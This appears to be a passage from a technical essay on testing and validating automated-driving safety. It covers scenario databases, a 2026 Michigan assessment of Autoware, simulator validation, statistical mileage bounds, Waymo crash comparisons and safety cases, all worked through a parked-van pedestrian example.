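Each source of test scenarios has a different gap. Recorded traffic shows how fast people usually walk and how often they step into the road, but it contains few near misses. Crash records contain the dangerous cases but not the similar encounters that ended safely, so they can't show how often such encounters lead to injury. Experts can suggest a scenario, such as a child chasing a ball into the road, before anyone has recorded it, but they can only guess how often it happens.

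Germany's PEGASUS project tried to bring these sources together. Kuwajima and colleagues describe it as a joint effort by carmakers, suppliers, toolmakers, certification bodies and research institutes to agree on test methods and build a common scenario database. The project uses the three levels of detail and sorts each scenario's contents into six layers: the road, its fixed equipment such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information such as maps.

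The international standard for this kind of testing is ISO 34502, *Scenario based safety evaluation framework* (ISO, 2022). It gives guidance on evaluating safety during product development, but it covers only limited-access highways, which excludes the van in a city street. It also leaves out comfort and traffic flow, so it doesn't address cars that are too timid.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) covers ordinary streets, and its March 2026 version added pedestrians. The association objects that a PEGASUS-style database covers only what somebody has recorded, and that public recordings seldom show why a sensor failed. Its framework instead starts from the physical ways driving can go wrong: something can disturb perception, other road users can get in the way, or the vehicle can lose grip. Combining road layouts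 with the movements of the car and surrounding vehicles gives 58 scenarios. Pedestrians add eight more, which combine two kinds of road, two car movements on each, and a pedestrian who is either already in the car's path or about to enter it.

The same physical reasoning helps with sensors. Many things can reduce the contrast in a camera's image, and testers may substitute one for another if the mechanism is the same and the test is at least as severe as anything in the ODD. The association rates clothes that match the background as having a large effect on a camera and a transparent umbrella as having a small one.

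Its framework has one serious gap for the van. It leaves out "pre-critical" situations, which carry a latent risk but no immediate hazard, on the grounds that anticipation should be left to competition between manufacturers. Its example is a vehicle ahead whose load looks likely to fall. A parked van with nobody yet in view seems to be another such situation. If so, the framework tests how the car reacts to the pedestrian but not whether it slowed down beforehand.

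Coverage can mean the share of listed scenarios tested, the share of the parameter ranges tested, or the share of real crashes that resemble a test. A developer can do well on one measure and badly on the others. For example, a single run with a walking adult in sunshine counts as testing "pedestrian enters the car's path", but covers almost none of the ranges in the van table. The Japanese association checks its list for omissions against crash data from Germany, the United States and Japan. This is useful, but it finds only the kinds of crash that human drivers have already had.

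### The behavioural safety assessment of October 2026

In October 2026 a team led from the University of Michigan published a two-part assessment in which outsiders test a car without knowing how its software works. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, and *Part II* (2026) gives the results. The team tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system popular with researchers, in a simulation of Mcity, the university's test track. The ODD was city driving at up to 30 mph, by day, in sunny or cloudy weather. The simulator gave the software the true position of every object, so the tests covered its decisions but not its perception.

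The first part, the behavioural competency test, resembles a driving test. For each of 14 competencies, the team went through these steps:

1. Describe the situation with one to three parameters. For a pedestrian, these are the distance ahead and the walking speed.
2. Fit the parameters to recorded human driving. For cars cutting in, there were 11,701 recorded examples.
3. Calculate the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision, and grade the case by how often human drivers brake that hard. (Where braking is not the natural response, they used acceleration or the time left for a lane change.)
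4. Discard trivial and impossible cases, and choose the rest so that harder regions get more of them.
5. Run each case three times. A single collision in any run fails the competency.

For pedestrians, the grades were:

| Difficulty | Braking needed | Share of recorded human braking that was at least this hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial (not tested) | below 0.33 m/s² | over 80% |
| Low | 0.33–1.96 m/s² | 10–80% |
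| Medium | 1.96–3.78 m/s² | 1–10% |
| High | 3.78–7.06 m/s² | under 1% |
| Impossible (not tested) | above 7.06 m/s² | more than tyres can deliver on a dry road |

Autoware passed six competencies and failed eight:

| Competency | Cases | Runs with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 | 0% |
| Respond to a car drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0% |
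| Respond to a pedestrian on a marked crossing | 50 | 0% |
| Respond to a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% |
| Respond to a traffic light | 40 | 0% |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Respond to a vehicle turning right | 72 | 2.8% |
| Enter a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Turn right | 37 | 32.4% |
| Respond to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| Respond to a vehicle turning left | 99 | 55.6% |
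| Respond to an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crossing | 33 | 78.8% |

The scenario in the last row is the most similar to the van example, although this pedestrian walks along the roadside in full view before turning into the road. The car was travelling at only 5 m/s (11 mph) and would have needed 4.6 m to stop, given the response time and braking assumed in the van example. Of the 99 runs, 78 ended in a collision, and in those the pedestrian started between 6.6 and 23.7 m away. Autoware gave way in only six runs, and in the other 15 it got past before the pedestrian arrived.

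The same software hit nobody in 150 runs at a marked crossing. Since the software had the pedestrian's exact position in both tests, the difference must come from how it decides when to yield. Testing only marked crossings would not have revealed the problem.

The difficulty grades did not predict where the car would fail. It hit the pedestrian in 78% of the low-difficulty runs, 89% of the medium ones and 73% of the high ones. The rate was slightly lower in the hardest runs because when a pedestrian steps out very close to the car, the car may pass while the pedestrian is still at the roadside. The grades measure how hard the car would have to brake, but Autoware mostly failed by braking late or too gently.

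Liu and colleagues also try to calculate how much they can conclude from a clean result. They assume that a car which passes one case will pass all sufficiently similar ones, and that the range of similar cases narrows as difficulty rises. When the ranges around the passed cases together cover every case being considered, they certify the competency at a stated confidence, here 95%. That confidence depends on the assumption about similar cases, which their own data give reason to doubt. In one case with a vehicle turning right, the car braked and avoided a collision in two runs that began 1.26 to 1.28 seconds from impact, but never braked in a third that began at 1.25 seconds.

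The second part, the driving intelligence test, has the car drive whole laps in simulated traffic. Each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. The team adjusted these error rates until the mix of crashes resembled local records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's data. Because crashes are rare, the simulator makes one nearby vehicle at a time behave more dangerously than usual, then corrects the final crash rate to account for this.

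After about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate. Human crashes are under-reported, but not by enough to explain a thousandfold difference. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had set out to test. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at just the wrong position, Autoware recalculated its path and got stuck, a fault its developers have since fixed. Autoware also repeatedly took its right of way against drivers who plainly weren't going to stop. At one junction it stopped on a green light and blocked the traffic behind, because it didn't account for the red light facing a car approaching from the side.

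These results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis. Liu and colleagues chose Autoware because it is accessible, and they acknowledge that it may not match systems like Waymo's. The 14 competencies correspond to crash types that made up 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. This figure doesn't measure the share of ways crashes happen that the tests cover, since one row of the table stands for every pedestrian who crosses away from a crossing, including those behind vans.

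### Simulation, test track and public road

The team then took two real cars to the Mcity track. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software passed all ten of its cases, five with a dummy car turning left and five with a dummy child crossing the road. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because Autoware passed some individual cases even in competencies it failed badly. A Lincoln fitted with Autoware drove on the empty track while a simulator supplied virtual traffic, and it had crashes much like those in the full simulation. In one, the Lincoln had a green light and braked for a virtual car running a red light, but still hit it.

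DGITM (2022) describes the combination that international regulators have in mind: an audit of the manufacturer, simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. For the van, the three kinds of test can show different things:

| Where | What it can show | What it can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | thousands of combinations, including ones that would injure somebody, and the same ones again after each software update | the effect of anything the simulator gets wrong |
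| Test track | how the real sensors, brakes and tyres perform | more than a small sample of combinations, or how real people move |
| Public road | how fast the car passes real vans, and how often people step out | dangerous cases on demand, or the same case twice |

Testers can learn more from public-road driving about a car's caution than about how it handles emergencies. At the encounter rate assumed earlier, a car would drive about 100,000 miles before 100 pedestrians stepped out, but a tester can check its speed at every parked van it passes.

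### Deciding whether to believe a simulator

Testers usually establish a simulator's credibility by running the same concrete scenarios in simulation and on a track and comparing the results. Suppose the simulator assumes that the car responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s², while the real car takes 0.6 s and brakes at 5.5 m/s². From 25 mph, the simulated car stops in 16.0 m and the real one in 18.1 m. In the concrete scenario above, where the pedestrian appears 17 m ahead, the simulated car stops a metre short of the pedestrian, but the real car hits the pedestrian at about 8 mph.

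Even if an error of this size looks acceptable in a validation report, the tester has to account for it when deciding whether a simulated run passes. Suppose 20 paired runs at 25 mph show that real stopping distances are 2.1 m longer on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The tester could accept a simulated run only if the car stops at least 2.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.9 m short of the pedestrian. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, about 97% of real runs would also end without contact. If the simulated car stops closer than this, the result is undecided and the scenario should be run on the track. The correction applies only to conditions like those of the paired runs, so agreement on a dry road does not validate the simulator for a wet one.

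Sensors are harder to validate than brakes. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association separates general requirements for each simulated sensor from requirements for reproducing a particular disturbance, such as rain. Many testers, including the Michigan team, avoid the problem by giving the planner the true positions of all objects. This can invalidate the van test, because unless the simulator withholds the positions of objects hidden behind the van, the planner slows down for a pedestrian whom no real sensor could have detected.

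Other road users must also behave realistically, including in how they react to the tested car. If a simulator replays recorded traffic, the car behind follows its recorded path whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes for the van earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may hit it, even though a real driver would have slowed down. Simulated drivers who are too considerate cause the opposite error, because they avoid crashes that the tested car's mistakes could cause in real traffic.

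The Michigan team's match with real crash rates is good evidence on this point, but it is less independent than it looks because the team had tuned the simulated drivers to reproduce crash records. A stronger check would be to predict crashes in a town whose records were not used in the tuning. That still wouldn't show how people behave around a driverless car, which they may treat differently from a car with a human driver.

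Some developers now use learned world models as simulators. A world model is trained on recordings to predict what the sensors will pick up next, given what the car does. Such simulators are attractive for end-to-end systems, which need realistic camera images and can't work from a list of object positions. Liu and colleagues name NVIDIA's Cosmos as a possible source of sensor data, and think that world models could also help to imitate human driving over longer periods. They did not test one, and conclude that making such simulations reliable will take more research.

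One reason for caution is that a world model generates what is plausible given its training data, which is not always physically possible. A pedestrian might walk behind a van and never come out, in a video that still looks convincing. The model may also provide no exact distances, so a program that checks a rule such as "always at least 1 m from a pedestrian" has to estimate them from generated images. And if the simulator and the driving software were trained on the same recordings, they may share the same gaps. Waymo, for example, has described its driving software, its simulator and the system that grades its driving as all built on one foundation model. If people with umbrellas were rare in the training data, the simulator would seldom test the driving software on them, so the simulated results would look better than they should.

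Paired runs can test a world model just as they test an ordinary simulator. Testers could record the van scenario on a track, have the model generate the same scene, and compare when the car begins to brake in each. They should include some scenes absent from the model's training data, because its errors are likely to be largest there.

### How a car can pass without driving well

Developers fix the faults a test reveals, and repeating the same test then shows mainly that the fixes worked. The driving intelligence test guards against this by randomising the traffic on every lap. For track tests, an authority could publish the logical scenario for the van, with its ranges, but keep the concrete values secret until the day of the test.

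Testers are right to leave out impossible scenarios, since no driver could pass them, but whether a scenario is possible depends on the car's speed. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 8 m ahead. Ignoring the response time, a car at 5 m/s needs to brake at 5²/(2 × 8) ≈ 1.6 m/s², which is low difficulty on the Michigan scale. A car at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) would need 11.2 m/s², so the case counts as impossible and the tester drops it. Liu and colleagues calculate difficulty from the speed at which the tested car drives on an empty road. A car that drives past vans too fast is therefore not tested on the cases in which its speed would do the most harm. It would be fairer to decide what is possible from the speed at which a careful driver would have approached.

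A car can look worse than it is when the other road users in a test don't react to it. In the Michigan cut-in test, the other vehicle holds its speed and ignores the tested car, partly because this is easy to reproduce on a track. If the other vehicle did the same in the right-turn test, some of Autoware's failures there are debatable. In 34 of the 36 collisions, Autoware had stopped by the end. Stopping with its front in another driver's path is bad driving, but many human drivers in the other vehicle would have braked.

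Tests most often reward the wrong behaviour by counting only collisions. Autoware passed the car-following test with no collisions in 120 runs by staying at least 5.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and typically 8.5. At 8.5 seconds, a lane carries fewer than 430 cars an hour. Liu and colleagues regard 0.9 to 2.2 seconds as normal. They grade each run on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative, but the grade doesn't affect whether the car passes.

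A car that stopped at every parked van until someone had checked behind it would never hit a pedestrian stepping out from behind one. The van test therefore needs a second version on the same street with nobody behind the van. The car fails this version if it takes, say, more than five seconds longer to get past the van than a careful human driver would.

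## Calculating how much evidence is enough

Fifty runs past the van without an injury are very weak evidence that a car meets a limit of 5 injuries per 100,000 encounters. A car that injured a pedestrian in 1 of every 100 encounters would complete 50 runs without an injury about 60% of the time.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the true probability of an injury in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−np). The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, and rules out anything higher:

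e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For the van, 3/n can be no more than 5 in 100,000, so n must be at least 60,000 encounters. At one encounter per 1,000 miles, that is 60 million miles of driving without an injury of this kind.

The 95% is a statement about the test. A car that is exactly at the limit, or worse, passes at most one time in twenty. The test does much less to protect good cars. A car twice as safe as it needs to be would still injure 1.5 people on average in 60,000 encounters, so it passes only 22% of the time. Allowing a few injuries makes the test fairer to good cars, but longer:

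| Injuries allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a car twice as safe as required passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 31% |
| 3 | 155,000 | 46% |
| 10 | 339,000 | 77% |

The tester has to choose a row before the test starts. Betschinske and colleagues point out that a tester who plans a clean test, sees an injury and then extends the test gives a bad car another chance to pass by luck. Sequential tests, which allow a decision at any point, avoid this problem but don't shorten a clean test much. To finish a clean test sooner while keeping the risk of passing a bad car at 1%, the tester would have to accept a greater than 92% chance of failing a car that is better than required.

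### The mileage argument

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to show that a fleet's death rate is low enough. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the bound to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. NHTSA's early estimates put the 2025 rate close to 1.1, so the required distance is still about 270 million miles.

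That only shows that the car is no worse than the average driver. Measuring its death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone. This is still true for any new developer, though a large commercial fleet can now cover 270 million miles after release.

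Both calculations assume that the miles are representative. Sixty million miles on roads without parked vehicles would contain no van encounters at all.

### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

The 2025 model by Betschinske and colleagues puts this calculation into the process of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards without a fault. Their worked example is automatic emergency braking that brakes for nothing, as a car might do for a shadow beside the van. The steps are:

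1. Identify the hazardous behaviour (needless braking) and the harm it can cause (a collision from behind).
2. Choose a benchmark, here the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause.
3. Turn the benchmark into an acceptance criterion A, here a maximum rate.
4. Choose a test method and a statistical model, and derive the validation target. For road driving with no failures allowed, the distance is −ln(α)/A, where α is the accepted risk of passing a bad car.
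5. Drive the distance and compare the result with the target.

Suppose, as an invented example, that A is one rear-end collision per million miles. At 95% confidence, the car must drive 3 million miles without once braking needlessly. ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a confidence level. The level used in its example requires only about a third of those 3 million miles, while 99% confidence requires about 50% more than 3 million.

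The target is also stricter than it has to be, because most needless braking hurts nobody. The model allows for this by dividing:

permitted rate of the behaviour = A / (P(exposed) × P(not controllable) × P(severe enough))

If another car is close behind in one of ten cases, and its driver fails to react in one of five of those, only 1 in 50 needless brakings leads to a collision. The autonomous car can then be allowed one needless braking per 20,000 miles, and 60,000 miles without one are enough evidence. This makes the required test distance fifty times shorter, but it depends on two fractions that also need evidence. The autonomous car's behaviour can change these fractions, for example if it tends to brake needlessly in dense traffic.

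A draft international specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests about as much road testing for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 ones. This amount is practical, but it doesn't follow from the formula. For higher levels of automation, the formula gives distances that nobody could drive before release.

### Ways to need less driving

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the test distance required, each of which relies on an assumption in place of some of the driving. They found that none is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and that none can replace road driving completely.

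The most useful method for the van is to split the injury rate into how often people step out and how often the car then injures them. Road driving measures the first, and simulation or a test track measures the second. If each estimate has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the combined result has at most a 5% chance. Suppose 100 people step out in front of a car in 100,000 miles. The upper limit on the encounter rate is then about 1.22 per 1,000 miles, which lowers the permitted injury probability from 5 to about 4.1 per 100,000 encounters. Showing with 97.5% confidence that the car meets this limit takes about 90,000 simulated encounters without an injury. So 100,000 road miles and 90,000 simulations can replace 60 million road miles, provided that the simulator is accurate and the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

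Testers can do the same for every scenario in the operational design domain and add up the results. This also assumes that the list of scenarios is complete and that the car behaves similarly between the values tested. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the second assumption is not true in general. For example, Autoware brakes inconsistently for a turning vehicle.

**Importance sampling** makes dangerous cases more common in the tests than they are on the road, and then corrects for it. The Michigan team used this idea to estimate Autoware's crash rate. If f(x) is how often case x occurs on the road and g(x) is how often the tester picks it, each injury counts f(x)/g(x):

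p ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(x)/g(x), summed over the tests that end in an injury

Suppose 1% of pedestrians step out very close to the car, and the tester simulates 10,000 encounters, half of them close ones. Each close encounter then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 20 of the close encounters end in an injury, and none of the others do, the estimate is 20 × 0.02/10,000, or 4 injuries per 100,000 encounters. With ordinary sampling, the tester would have needed about half a million encounters to see 20 injuries. The standard error is 0.9 per 100,000, so the upper limit is about 5.5. This is slightly above the permitted 5, so the tester would have to run more simulations.

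The weak point is the 5,000 encounters that were not close. A single injury among them would add 20 per 100,000 to the estimate. There were none, but by the zero-failure bound this shows only that the injury rate in such encounters is below 60 per 100,000, twelve times the limit. The method therefore relies on the tester already knowing which cases are dangerous. If the detector fails on people with umbrellas at any distance, the tester has concentrated on the wrong cases. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that applied importance sampling to road routes, where far more parameters vary than in a simulation.

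**Extreme value theory** uses near misses, which are much more common than collisions. The tester records how close the car came to each pedestrian, fits a curve to the smallest gaps and extends it to zero. One standard curve gives the chance that a gap already below 1 m ends in contact as

(1 + ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ (in metres) describes how spread out the small gaps are and ξ describes the shape of the tail. For ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−1/σ). Suppose 1% of encounters have a gap below 1 m and σ is 0.2 m:

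| Shape ξ | Chance that a gap below 1 m ends in contact | Contacts per 100,000 encounters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 7 |
| +0.1 | 1.7% | 17 |

With 10,000 encounters the tester has 100 small gaps to fit, and the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so all three rows are plausible even though they differ by a factor of 17. Still, the tester has learned something about an event that may not have happened in any of the encounters. Åsljung and others predicted collision rates from recorded driving in this way, according to Betschinske and colleagues. The predictions were consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than the zero-failure test, but they depended heavily on the measure of closeness.

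The extra assumption is that collisions differ from near misses only in severity. This seems reasonable for a car that brakes a little late, but much less so for a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian at all, because that car may keep comfortable gaps in every other encounter and then hit somebody at full speed.

**Prior evidence** can also count if the tester uses Bayesian statistics, which start from a distribution of beliefs about the failure rate and update it with the test results. If the starting distribution treats all rates as equally likely, the van still needs 60,000 clean encounters. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, puts more weight on rates near zero, so the van needs only about 38,000, even though the tester has learned nothing more about it. A developer might also want to start from real evidence, such as results from an earlier model, but Betschinske and colleagues know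 of no standard method for deciding how much that evidence should count. They recommend the even distribution until there is an accepted method.

### What driverless fleets have shown

Evidence from fleets in service needs fewer of these assumptions. Waymo publishes crash counts for 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026 and compares them with the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals come from a Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as exact.

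| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, and they have been stable. A Waymo study summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles, and 55% fewer crashes among all those reported to the police.

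The improvement varies a lot between types of crash:

| Injury crashes by type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

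Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in many of them the other driver probably hit the Waymo. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists 14 actual rear-end contacts from the company's early driving in Phoenix, and in all of them another vehicle hit the Waymo. These crash counts don't show whether Waymo's cars brake in ways that other drivers find hard to predict.

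The pedestrian row allows a rough check of the van limit. Seven crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 4.8 per 100 million miles, just under the illustrative limit of 5. So the fleet as a whole would have met the limit even if all seven pedestrians had stepped out from behind parked vehicles.

Figures for individual cities need more careful interpretation. In the Atlanta area, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries over 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

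### What the data can say about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, its 271.3 million miles would include about three deaths, and having none would just satisfy the zero-failure bound. But Waymo vehicles have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, according to Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks such incidents, a Tesla hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco at about 95 mph, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. With one death, the upper limit rises to about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the national rate.

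The Waymo was stopped at a red light, so it would be odd to count this crash against its software. In a similar fatal crash in Dallas in August 2026, another car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). But if a comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes the Waymo didn't cause, it must also leave out crashes the human drivers didn't cause, and police data rarely make this easy.

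In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman called it disingenuous of Waymo to suggest that it was already saving lives. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 rides a week, and he estimated that at this rate it would need perhaps 20 years without a single death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. The fleet has since grown so fast that this timetable is obsolete, but his statistical point still holds because the crash record on deaths alone doesn't yet show a benefit. The reduction in serious injuries makes a benefit likely, since a car with 95% fewer serious crashes would have to be extraordinarily prone to fatal ones to kill as many people. Any reduction in deaths is still inferred from injuries rather than measured directly.

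### Objections to the comparison

A common complaint, which Quartz (2026) reports from analysts, is that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The human benchmark partly addresses this by using police records from the same counties, leaving out freeways, and giving more weight to the districts where the cars drive most. This adjustment matters a great deal, because the human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles on the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 on the Phoenix one. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, since mileage data for human drivers come as annual averages. No adjustment can show how the cars would perform in snow or in a city where they have never driven.

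Human and driverless crashes are also reported differently. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from an American research institute funded by insurers, notes that around half of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, while driverless operators once had to report even a car scraping its underside when entering a car park. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the missing reports. Without this correction, its reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so most of the reduction does not depend on it. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

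Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles can cause a larger error. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad.

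Robotaxis also travel without passengers some of the time, which could lower their injury counts because nobody is inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. This is a good answer, because the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. If sober, attentive drivers have 40% fewer injury crashes than the average, as the earlier example assumed, Waymo's advantage over them would be about 70%. As for old cars, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results:

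| Compared with | Property-damage claims | Bodily-injury claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All human-driven vehicles | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Latest-generation vehicles | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

Newer brakes and driver assistance therefore explain very little of the difference, which largely disposes of the "risk subsidy" objection in Waymo's case.

Waymo's employees wrote most of the crash studies, and the company supplies the mileage data. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Outsiders can check the crash counts against the reports operators must file with NHTSA, and can rerun the comparison using files Waymo publishes. These checks make a large error unlikely, but they don't independently verify the mileage.

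Other operators publish much less. Futurism's *Wreck Less* reports that Tesla had three crashes in the first month of its robotaxi service, with 10 to 20 vehicles. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate, and even with it, three crashes are consistent with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes a month. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) pooled 23.4 million miles that all companies reported in California, and calculated 1.67 incidents per million miles. It warns that this rate is hard to compare with human crash rates, because the incidents include near misses and come from several jurisdictions, while the miles are only Californian. The evidence from Waymo therefore does not apply to driverless cars in general.

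### When the software changes

A validation target applies to one system, but the system keeps changing. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small software changes can alter behaviour enough that earlier results no longer represent the system. Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many software releases, which the company pools because smaller portions would have less statistical power. Waymo says that recent miles dominate the total and that it assesses each new release separately before deployment.

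Pooling miles from different releases can hide a bad one. If the release that drove the last tenth of the miles had three times the usual injury-crash rate, the pooled rate would rise by only 20%, from 0.67 to 0.80 per million miles, and the fleet would still appear 79% safer than human drivers.

Looking at one release at a time avoids this but leaves little data. Waymo's reported total grew by about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If the company replaced its software every six weeks (an invented interval), each version would drive about 23 million miles. Human drivers would have about 87 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo about 15, so a general decline would soon be visible. But for the van, even 23 million miles without an injury would show only that the rate is below 13 per 100 million miles, more than twice the limit. The version under test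 would be replaced before the fleet had driven the necessary 60 million miles.

Developers can recover some of the old evidence by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues consider this sound if only the software has changed and the developer has validated the replay. Replacing or moving the sensors changes the data the software receives, and a different vehicle's vibration may change it too. In July 2026, Waymo began testing its sixth-generation system on the Hyundai IONIQ 5 with a specialist on board, although the system was already driving other vehicles.

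Replay has another weakness if engineers used the same recordings to improve the software. In 2019 Waymo's test cars in Phoenix drove 6.1 million miles with trained operators, who sometimes took over to avoid a possible collision. Schwall and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over. Together with 65,000 driverless miles, the data included 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones. The simulations used the software that was in the car at the time, because the newest version had already been improved using those events and its results could have been misleading. Developers need new encounters to find out whether a release that avoids every old collision can also avoid collisions in situations that weren't used to improve it.

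A developer could also count the previous version's miles at a discount. If that version drove 60 million miles without a van injury and each mile counts as half, the new version needs another 30 million miles without one. If each mile counts as a tenth, it needs 54 million. The right discount depends on how much the update changed the car's behaviour around parked vehicles, which is largely what the test is meant to find out.

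## Making the safety case and deciding on release

Deciding how much an earlier version's miles should count takes judgement, as do many other steps between test results and a decision to put a car on the road. Developers set out these judgements in a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear, aviation, rail and medical-device industries already rely on safety cases, according to the *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) from Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks.

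### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for Britain's defence laboratory, define the three parts of a safety case. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system, such as "the car slows down for parked vans". Evidence is factual, such as a log of 1,000 passes. The argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. If all 1,000 passes were in dry weather, for example, the argument must give a reason to think the car also slows down in the rain.

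No evidence can directly support a claim as vague as "the car is safe", so engineers develop it in steps. Bloomfield and colleagues allow five kinds:

| Step | What it does | Example for the van |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concretion | gives a vague claim an exact meaning | "safe near parked vans" becomes "injures at most 5 pedestrians in 100,000 encounters" |
| Decomposition | divides a claim into parts | one claim for dry roads and one for wet roads |
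| Substitution | replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent | results for the previous software stand in for the new version |
| Calculation or proof | derives a value | the speed limit follows from the gap and the walking speed |
| Evidence incorporation | ties the lowest claim to a fact | the log of 1,000 passes |

Each step needs a "side claim" to justify it. For the substitution in the table, the side claim is that both versions of the software drive alike near parked vehicles. A reviewer should probably spend more time on side claims than on the evidence, because even a good measurement may be of the wrong thing.

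Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in goal structuring notation, which Tim Kelly developed in the 1990s. Claims are called "goals" and go in rectangles, reasoning steps are "strategies" in parallelograms, and items of evidence are "solutions" in circles. Boxes with rounded sides hold the context, such as the ODD. The top goal branches downwards until every branch ends in a solution.

### A safety case for the parked van

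Let the top claim be that, within its ODD, the car injures a pedestrian in at most 5 of every 100,000 encounters with people stepping out from behind parked vehicles. Four claims might support it (the numbers are again illustrative):

| Subject | Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ODD | the car drives itself only where the speed limit is 30 mph or less and rain is no heavier than 7.6 mm/h | fleet logs compared with maps and weather records |
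| Rule | the car always keeps to its speed limit for hidden areas, which protects anyone who steps out at walking pace | the derivation of the limit, and 1,000 recorded passes |
| Perception | the detector misses a newly visible pedestrian for half a second in at most 2 of 100,000 approaches | 150,000 recorded approaches without such a miss |
| Tests | the whole car injures a pedestrian in at most 5 of 100,000 realistic encounters | 60,000 simulated encounters without an injury, and track runs that validate the simulator |

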